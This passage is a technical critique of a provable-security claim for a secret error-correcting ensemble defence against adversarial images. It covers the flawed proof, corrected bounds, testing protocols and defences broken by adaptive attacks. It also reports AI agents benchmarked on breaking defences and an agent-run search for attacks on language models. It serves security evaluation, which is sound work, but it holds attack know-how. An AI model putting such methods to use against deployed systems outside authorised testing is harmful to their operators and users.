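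The argument for it relies on the symmetry between the two sides of a split. Swapping them also swaps the trained classifier's outputs, so each classifier is equally likely to return plus or minus on any query. The string of outputs is therefore uniformly random. One vote can affect the result only if the other M − 1 outputs lie at the edge of the region around some codeword. Shi and colleagues count the strings at the edges of all N regions and divide by the number of possible strings.

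This is incorrect because the codewords are not fixed before the server draws the splits. They are the rows of the same random table whose columns are the splits. A classifier trained to return a column's sign for cats usually does so when given a picture of a cat. So although the string of outputs and the codeword for cat are each uniformly random, they are nearly identical on a picture of a cat.

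If the two were unrelated, the ensemble would be useless because it would abstain on practically every photograph. A random string of 100 signs lies within the required distance of one of ten codewords with probability about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Take a query on which each classifier disagrees with the codeword for y 10% of the time. The ensemble returns y if fewer than 10 of the 100 classifiers disagree. One particular classifier is decisive when exactly 9 of the other 99 disagree, because its own vote then determines whether the total is 9 or 10. The probability is

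C(99, 9) · 0.1⁹ · 0.9⁹⁰ ≈ 0.13

where C(99, 9) is the number of ways to choose 9 classifiers out of 99. Leaving the classifier out changes the answer only if it also disagrees, which happens about 1.3% of the time. Either figure exceeds the stated limit by more than ten orders of magnitude. The looser formula in the first version of the paper gives 1.7%, still far below the 13% chance of a decisive vote.

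| Share of classifiers that disagree with the codeword | Chance that one given classifier is decisive |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.014% |
| 5% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 0.17% |
| 50% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The chance is as small as the lemma requires only in the last row, where the outputs are unrelated to the codeword. Even for a picture that the ensemble recognises easily, with 2% disagreement, the chance is far above the limit.

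An attacker could find queries near the 10% row without contacting the server. The data and the training algorithm are public, so the attacker can build a similar ensemble, blend a photograph with noise until about a tenth of the members disagree, and put the result in the batch.

The lemma also implies something false. If no single column of the server's table had more than a 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ chance of affecting an answer, then replacing all 100 columns with fresh random ones, one at a time, would almost never change an answer. Two ensembles built independently would therefore agree on nearly every query, and an attacker could get nearly all the server's answers by building their own ensemble. But on the query with 10% disagreement, the ensemble returns y 45% of the time and abstains 55% of the time, so two independent ensembles give different answers about half the time.

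Each such answer also reveals a little about every classifier. Before the query, the attacker gives each classifier a 10% chance of disagreeing with the codeword on that picture. An answer of y lowers that chance to 7.4%, and an answer of ω raises it to 12.2%. The change ρ can then depend on all the columns at once, so the third step of the proof, which treats the M events as independent, no longer follows.

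The theorem's claim about queries has no valid proof, but none of this is an attack on the ensemble. One answer reveals little about any single classifier, and even many answers may not be enough to find a successful change.

### What holds without queries

An attacker that makes no queries has to choose ρ before learning anything about the table. In that case, the proof doesn't need Lemma A.1, and its last two steps are correct except for two minor errors.

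In one slip, Shi and colleagues leave the factor N − 1 out of the final bound, though they include it when they add up the chances. The factor is needed because the fourth step covers only one wrong class t, while the attacker wins with any of the N − 1 wrong classes. The table shows the factor's effect for M = 200, r = 0.1 and N = 10. The last column adds up the exact binomial probabilities instead of using Hoeffding's inequality.

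| δ | Published bound | With the factor of 9 | Exact sum, with the factor of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | no limit | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.018 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.00012 | 0.0011 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here that the published figures are still true. To get 0.00012 from the inequality, the server would need about 250 classifiers instead of 200.

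The other slip concerns natural errors. The proof needs the probability that f puts x + ρ on t's side, but the assumption limits the probability that ρ changes the output. These are different if f already puts the unaltered x on t's side, since ρ then has nothing to change. If that happens with probability η, the corrected bound is

(N − 1) · exp(−2M((δ − η)/2 − r)²)

With η = 5% and δ = 0.5, it is 0.017, about 140 times the published figure. Someone who measures δ can avoid the correction by counting how often the altered input is on y's side, regardless of how the classifier labeled the original.

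The challenge also guarantees that F(x) = y, which excludes some of the possible tables. Dividing the bound by the probability that F(x) = y accounts for this. The division barely changes the bound for a picture that the ensemble reliably recognises.

So the proof covers a transfer attack computed from the public data alone, but not even one round of the queries that Papernot and colleagues used to improve their substitute model. Shi and colleagues had presented that round as a case their theorem handles.

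### A weaker bound that allows queries

The counting argument of Głuch and Urbanke can take the place of Lemma A.1. Each answer is one of N labels or ω, so Q queries, adaptive or not, can lead to at most (N + 1)^Q different changes ρ. Multiplying the bound for an attacker without queries by that number limits the chance of success to

(N + 1)^Q · (N − 1) · exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²)

This derivation is also original to this reference. It ignores natural errors, or equivalently, takes δ as the chance that the altered input stays on y's side. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* uses a related principle, that if an algorithm's output has a short description, it can't reveal much about hidden data.

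 That 2015 paper applies it to analysts who choose each new analysis in the light of earlier results.

The new bound allows adaptive queries, which the original theorem did not, but it allows far fewer queries. The number grows only in proportion to M, whereas under the original theorem it would have grown exponentially. With ten classes, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the server needs about 53 more classifiers for each extra query. To keep the attacker's chance of success below 1%, the server needs about 2,800 classifiers for 50 queries and 53,400 for 1,000. An ensemble with fewer classifiers may still be secure, but this argument doesn't prove it.

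### Ten classes and 511 splits

Dietterich and Bakiri pointed out that k classes allow at most 2^(k−1) − 1 usable columns, because swapping a column's plus and minus signs gives the same split, and a column with only one sign doesn't separate any classes. For ten classes, the limit is 511. If the server draws 200 columns at random, it gets only about 165 different splits.

In the table with four classes, columns 1, 3 and 6 split the classes the same way, as do columns 7 and 10. If training adds no randomness, identical splits produce classifiers that differ only in the swapped signs. Only two distinct classifiers then produce the five positions where cat and dog differ, so an attacker who fools both gets the answer "dog".

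Repeated splits don't invalidate the bound for an attacker without queries, because the server still draws each column independently. But they change what the assumption means. An attacker can train all 511 classifiers on the public data, and 256 of them separate y from t. With δ = 0.5, the assumption is that no permitted change moves x to t's side in more than half of those 256. The attacker can use their gradients to search for a counterexample. The secret table gives no protection against this search, since the attacker doesn't need to know which splits the server drew.

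With enough classifiers, the assumption implies that almost certainly no successful change exists. A CIFAR-10 photograph has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions at the usual budget. With r = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, their chances of success add up to less than 1% once the ensemble has about 194,000 classifiers. Even an attacker who knew the whole table would then almost certainly fail. The assumption, which Shi and colleagues introduced to make attacks hard to find, would therefore give information-theoretic security for x.

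### Why a faster computer doesn't help

The first version of the paper described the ensemble as "computationally secure", and its stated aim was to make successful changes hard to compute even where they exist. But neither the assumption nor the proof limits the attacker's running time. Shi (2020) acknowledges this about the assumption in *Cryptographic approaches to security and optimization in machine learning*, and explains that the security comes from drawing the split after the attacker has fixed ρ.

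The bound gives query-bounded security, which holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Such an attacker could work out how often each permitted change succeeds over all possible tables and return the one that succeeds most often, but could learn about the particular table the server drew only through queries.

The secret is also smaller than the 2,000 random signs in a table for ten classes and 200 classifiers. The order of the columns doesn't affect the ensemble's answers, and neither does reversing all the signs in a column. If training has no randomness, only the number of times each split occurs matters, and about 605 bits are enough to record that. One answer carries at most about 3.5 bits, so a method that can identify any possible ensemble needs at least 175 queries. An attacker with unlimited time could go through all the possible ensembles and discard those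 that don't fit the answers. The proof does not depend on that search being slow.

For computational security, the assumption would have to cover only changes that an efficient attacker can find. Changes that fool nearly every split could still exist, as long as no efficient attacker could find them. The reduction is efficient, since it only trains classifiers and runs the attack once, but it would still need a valid way to answer the attack's queries without the hidden classifier.

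### How the claim changed

The first version called the ensemble computationally secure and defined security as holding for every x. The second version narrowed the definition to one x at a time. Shi, whose thesis repeats the second version's theorem and Lemma A.1, describes the guarantee as one for a "restricted but still practical attack setting". The setting is restricted to attackers who query in a constant number of rounds, and the proof covers only one round. Shi explicitly excludes attacks that make tens of thousands of adaptive queries.

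The second version also added a stronger-sounding claim, which the thesis repeats. For an attacker with one round of queries, the error rate under attack supposedly "converges to twice the standard test error" as the number of classes increases. The theorem doesn't imply this, because δ is the rate at which a change fails to fool a single random classifier, not the rate at which attacks fool the ensemble. "Twice" presumably comes from the theorem's limit on δ, which approaches 2r as M grows, since r has to be slightly above the members' test error.

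Suppose the members' test error is just under 5% and r is 5%. The theorem then implies that if every change to an input fails on more than about 10% of random splits, the attacker's chance of success falls towards zero as M, the number of classifiers, grows. If some change fails less often, the theorem sets no limit on the error under attack, which could be anywhere up to 100%. The claim instead suggests that attacks would fool a large ensemble on about 10% of inputs.

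## Testing a security claim by attack

The ensemble theorem guarantees protection for a challenge point only if every permitted change fails on more than a fraction 2r of the random two-way splits. Theory doesn't give this failure rate, δ, so Shi and colleagues tried to measure it by running attacks.

### Attacks on single two-way classifiers

They trained 40 two-way classifiers on CIFAR-10, each on its own random split of the ten classes. Their substitute was a ten-class wide residual network, the same design as the classifiers. For every test image, they took each wrong class as a target and computed a change on the substitute with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using two iterated gradient methods, one with momentum. They counted how often the change flipped a two-way classifier's answer, using only the classifiers whose split separated the image's own class from the target class.

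Shi and colleagues averaged the results for each pair of classes, and for two pairs they also plotted the success rate on each image. They found that the assumption holds for most images unless the target is "frog", in which case it fails for many. The pair from deer to frog seemed to have the highest average. They suggest that frogs are so distinct from the other nine classes that a network learns a kind of frog detector, whichever group the split puts frogs in. If so, a change that triggers the detector in one network will probably trigger it in most others, and hiding the split gives little protection.

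They conclude that the assumption holds for most pairs, but a majority is not enough, because the attacker may choose the target. Only 9 of the 90 ordered pairs have frog as the target, yet those nine cover every challenge point that isn't a frog. Suppose a change from deer to frog fails on only 10% of the splits that separate the two, and all the other votes already match the frog codeword. With 200 classifiers and r = 0.1, the outputs differ from that codeword in about 10 positions on average. The ensemble accepts up to 19 differences, so it returns "frog" more than 99% of the time.

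The first version of the paper described a similar test on MNIST, with 30 classifiers, a budget of 0.3 and the one-step fast gradient sign method. The average success rate was only 0.14 even for the most vulnerable pair of digits, from 1 to 7. But the attack was weak, since even the undefended network used as the substitute had kept 61.6% accuracy under a black-box attack.

Shi and colleagues also ran the MNIST attack with a budget of 1, to illustrate how robust their assumption was. With that budget every pixel can take any value, so an attacker could replace the image of a 1 with a real image of a 7, and nearly every classifier that separates the two digits would change its answer. The assumption is therefore false at that budget, and a low success rate would only mean that the attack missed changes that certainly exist.

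Tests like these can disprove the assumption but can't confirm it, because δ is the lowest failure rate among all permitted changes, and a test measures only the failure rate of the one change the attack found.

### What twenty classifiers can show

Even for that one change, the samples were small. A random split separates two given classes half the time, so 40 classifiers provide about 20 usable ones for each pair of classes, and the 30 in the first version provided about 15.

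Suppose a change fails on 5 of 20 classifiers. Its estimated failure rate is 25%, just above the 20% required when r = 0.1. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%, and over that range the theorem's guarantee goes from none to substantial. The table shows the corrected bound for an attacker without queries, using an ensemble of 200 classifiers with ten classes and r = 0.1.

| Failures in 20 | 95% interval for the failure rate | Attacker's chance if δ is at the low end | Attacker's chance if δ is at the high end |
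|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% to 49% | no limit | below 0.2% |
| 10 | 27% to 73% | no limit | below 10⁻¹¹ |
| 15 | 51% to 91% | below 0.07% | below 10⁻²¹ |

The sample of 20 classifiers would support a useful guarantee only if a change failed on at least about three quarters of them and no other permitted change fooled more.

Small samples also make it hard to identify the weakest images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each class. If every change truly failed on half of all splits, about 21 of those 1,000 images would still show five or fewer failures in 20 by chance. Some weak images would look safe for the same reason. To deal with this, a tester can pick the weakest images with one set of classifiers and measure them again on another.

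Telling a failure rate of 25% from one of 20% takes about 290 usable classifiers. With ten classes, a tester can instead eliminate sampling error over splits by training a classifier for each of the 511 possible splits, about thirteen times as many as Shi and colleagues trained. Of these splits, 256 separate any given pair of classes. The remaining randomness comes from training, and training each split a few times would show how much it matters. This doesn't work for a task with 1,000 classes, which has far too many splits.

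### The attack on the whole ensemble

Shi and colleagues tested the complete ensemble with the substitute-model attack of Papernot and colleagues, using several rounds of queries. Their theorem covers only one round, so this experiment was their evidence that the ensemble withstands more. They report good adversarial accuracy when r is low.

The ensemble faced an easier test than its members had faced individually. The attacker used a substitute with two fully connected layers, a simple design quite unlike the ensemble's wide residual networks, and computed the final change to the input in a single gradient step. The tests of the individual classifiers had used a residual-network substitute and iterated attacks. Such choices can determine the result, as they did for the vision transformer in the comparison by Wang and colleagues.

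Shi and colleagues also switched off abstention while the attacker was making queries, because the attack software couldn't handle a classifier that abstains. They set r to 1/2, which makes the ensemble answer nearly every query, and applied the real threshold only when scoring the results. This may have helped the attacker, since a label reveals which codeword is nearest and ω doesn't. But the attacker never learned which inputs the deployed ensemble would reject, and the attack did nothing to avoid them. A change that only scattered the votes produced ω, which counted as a success for the defender.

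A stronger attack would use the public data to search for a change that moves most of the possible two-way classifiers to the target's side at once, so that a wrong label passes the threshold.

An obvious way to strengthen the ensemble is to train its members on attacked images, the usual method of robust training. Shi and colleagues say this doesn't fit their design because it makes each member less accurate on ordinary images, which raises r and weakens the guarantee. The objection isn't decisive, because the theorem depends on δ/2 − r and robust training should also raise δ. If the members' error rose from 5% to 10% but δ rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the ensemble would gain overall.

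### Defences that failed under better attacks

Many published defences have done well in their designers' tests and then failed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises these failures. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods in 2017. Of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the classifier robust, and attacks adapted to them got round this. Adapted attacks also defeated another thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) put the total number of broken peer-reviewed defences at more than thirty.

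The defense most similar to the ensemble, by Verma and Swami, is among the thirteen. It also gave each class a codeword, but took the codewords from Hadamard matrices, in which any two rows differ in half their positions. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) describes how four networks produced all 16, 32 or 64 bits of the defense's output, so each network supplied 16 bits in the largest version. The bits from one network share most of their computation, so a single change to the image can shift many of them together. The networks also tended to resemble each other, because in many cases all of them learned from the entire set of classes. A later design by Song and colleagues used one network per bit, as Shi and colleagues do, and chose the code so that the networks would learn different features.

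*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* beat the thirteen defences in 2020, even though all thirteen teams had already tried attacks adapted to their own defence. Those attempts were incomplete. No single strategy would have beaten every defence.

This defeat doesn't carry over directly to the ensemble of Shi and colleagues, because the attackers had the complete model, including the codewords. But it does suggest that an error-correcting code gives little protection by itself and that most of the protection has to come from the hidden table. Testing that requires attackers with the access that the challenge grants. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) complained that the evaluations of many recent defences had concentrated on white-box attacks and hadn't properly examined black-box ones. They tested nine defences, including one based on error-correcting codes, against black-box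 attackers who adapt to the defence.

A standard attack can fail because it optimises the wrong objective. Some defences give each of the K classes a second output, called a dummy class. Training steers attacked images into the dummy class for their true label, and the defence converts that dummy class back to the true label. A standard attack tries to push the true class's score below some other score. The dummy class's score is the easiest to raise, so the attack stops there and the defence still gives the right answer. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead lowers the scores of the true class and its dummy together. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the measured robustness of a leading defence of this type was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under DAWA.

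Users always get a real label, so the dummy class isn't an abstention, but an abstaining classifier causes the same problem for testers. An attack that only tries to leave the true class will often land on ω, and the tester will record a success for the defence. This probably weakens the test on the whole ensemble.

### Secrets and randomness

A secret can protect a classifier only until an attacker works it out. AI-Guardian, a defence from 2023, relied on a secret pattern that the server added to inputs. Nicholas Carlini recovered the pattern by querying the model, which left the defended classifier no more robust than an undefended one. Testers who assumed that attackers couldn't learn the pattern would have missed this weakness.

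*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that uses one secret bit for each pixel value. The detector converts each value to a whole number, then rounds it down or up to a neighbouring prime, depending on the secret bit. A value of 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41. The detector finds the training images nearest to the input, once using the rounded values and once using the features that a neural network computes. An attack should disturb these two sets of neighbours differently, so the detector flags an input when the mismatch is large.

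The detector distinguished clean images from altered ones with more than 95% accuracy for 12 of 13 standard attacks and 85.7% for the other, Gaussian blur. Kaul and colleagues then designed two attacks against their own detector. In both, the attacker knew the design but not the secret bits, and chose changes that would keep the mismatch small on average over the possible bits. Detection fell to between 84% and 90%.

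This is a better test than most of the broken defences had at first, because the attacker takes both the design and the secret into account. But the designers of the thirteen defences had also attacked their own work, so outsiders need to confirm the result. It would also help to compare these figures with detection when the attacker knows the bits, since similar figures would mean the secret contributes very little. "Provable" in the title refers to theorems that rest on assumptions about how the network behaves near each image, and Kaul and colleagues say to read these theorems as local results.

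How a tester should handle randomness depends on when the server draws it. Shi and colleagues draw the random table once, so the tester has to build the ensemble many times and measure how often an attack beats a new build. Testing ten thousand images against one build doesn't measure this rate, because a single lucky or unlucky table affects all the results.

Other defences draw fresh randomness for every input, for example by adding noise and then using a generative model to clean the image. Testing such a defence with too few random draws can make it look stronger than it is. A gradient computed from one draw mostly reflects that draw, so the attacker has to average gradients over many draws to find a direction that works in general. Scoring each altered image only once also hides the effect of repeated attempts. If each image succeeds on 10% of draws, scoring each one once suggests about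 90% robustness, but an attacker who submits the same image 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The test rules therefore need a limit on how many times the attacker may submit the final image.

### Weak points behind a good average

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* examines how misleading an average can be. The auditors mislabel a small share of the training images, chosen because they seem to lie near a decision boundary, and then train a defended network as usual. For each mislabeled image whose wrong label the network has learned, they search for a small change to the image that makes the network predict the original label.

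In one test, researchers planted 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and trained the network on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images, while the search succeeded on 91.10% of the planted ones. The network's accuracy on ordinary tests hardly changed, so those tests did not reveal these weak spots.

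The planted images couldn't serve as challenge points, because the network mislabels them before any attack, and a "successful" change makes its answer correct. The 91.10% figure shows that a network with a decent average can have inputs where almost any attempt succeeds, so a tester who wants to know about a particular x has to measure x. The figure doesn't show that the test set contains correctly labelled images as weak as these.

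The same paper distinguishes claims by what it takes to refute them. One counterexample refutes a certificate but does not refute a claim of 60% robust accuracy, which already allows for 40% failures. A claim about the challenge for a single x puts an upper bound on the attacker's chance of winning over all the ways of building F, so refuting it takes repeated wins at that x against different builds.

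Someone judging a challenge also needs to know the accuracy on honest inputs, reported separately from the accuracy on attacks. Shi and colleagues report true and adversarial accuracy across a range of r, which shows how much a low threshold reduces true accuracy. The headline figure of Kaul and colleagues combines clean and altered images. If a test set holds equal numbers of each, a score of 90% could mean that the detector misses 10% of attacks and rejects 10% of honest images, or that it misses 20% of attacks and rejects no honest images. Kaul and colleagues also report the two rates separately.

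### A sound test of the ensemble

For the ensemble with ten classes, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Publish everything except the table, including the list of challenge points, the budget, r, the number of classifiers and the claimed limit on the attacker's chance.
2. Train a classifier for each of the 511 splits several times, and set some of the copies aside.
3. For each challenge point and each wrong class, use the remaining copies to search for a change that moves as many of them as possible to the target's side. Measure its failure rate on the copies set aside. The lowest rate found is an upper estimate of δ for that point.
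4. Draw thousands of random tables, assemble each ensemble from the copies set aside, and count how often the change produces a wrong label with the threshold in force.
5. Play the game with queries, drawing a new hidden table each time. The attacker sends the permitted batch to the ensemble with abstention switched on, and then returns a change.
6. Report true accuracy and the attacker's success rate at the same r. Give the rate for the weakest points as well as the average, after measuring those points again on fresh copies.

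The small number of splits makes this affordable. Without it, a thousand ensembles of 200 classifiers would require training 200,000 networks.

If the attacker wins none of 300 games in the fifth step, the tester can say with 95% confidence that this attack wins less than 1% of the time. A different attack might still win every game. The third step therefore matters more than the number of games, and the tester should invite outsiders to attempt it.

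### AI agents as attackers

Adapting an attack to a defence used to take an expert's time, so few defences were tested against more than one or two such attacks. Language models have begun to reduce the work this takes. In the attack on AI-Guardian, GPT-4 wrote all the code under Carlini's direction. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents (language models that can run programs and act on the results) can break a defence without such direction.

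Carlini and colleagues started with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to one preprint server over ten years and narrowed these to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of that code wouldn't run even after a few hours of work, which makes the claims harder to check. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from an online course, which are clean, simple reimplementations of published ideas.

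The agent gets the paper, the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change each one. The limit is 8/255 for photographs and 0.3 for MNIST. The agent has to return altered versions of the images, and it breaks a defence if they cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half of what it was.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
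| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The first two rows come from the March 2025 preprint, and the last two from the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published that July. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the shares for current agents are probably much higher.

In the preprint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 published defences to run in a usable form and obtained a usable gradient for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and an iterated attack on 11. Most failures came from handling research code and from operations that have no gradient. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. When an agent fails against a defence, the defence's awkward code may be the reason, so a tester should check the logs before concluding that the defence works.

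Carlini and colleagues say that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defences, so a successful attack in the benchmark isn't a definitive break. The agents also had complete access to each defence. To test the ensemble under the challenge's own rules, a tester could give an agent all the public information, hide the table and allow only the permitted queries. At the preprint's costs of $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, a tester could probably afford many attempts.

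Agents have also started to invent attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes an automated search, run by agents, that found stronger attacks on language models than any of the more than 30 existing methods in the comparison. Testers can already use current agents to attack image classifiers, even if no comparable result exists for them, and designers who haven't tried this on their defence have skipped an easy test.

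Evaluation has improved in some respects, since researchers now expect adapted attacks and standard tools such as AutoAttack catch many of the older mistakes. But the dummy-class defence still appeared twice as robust as it was, because its designers had found a way around what a standard tool measured. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* also finds serious limits in the defences that have survived. Adversarial training still withstands attacks, but it scales poorly and doesn't carry over to other kinds of change. The certificates from randomised smoothing usually cover only very small changes, and people can fail to notice larger ones.
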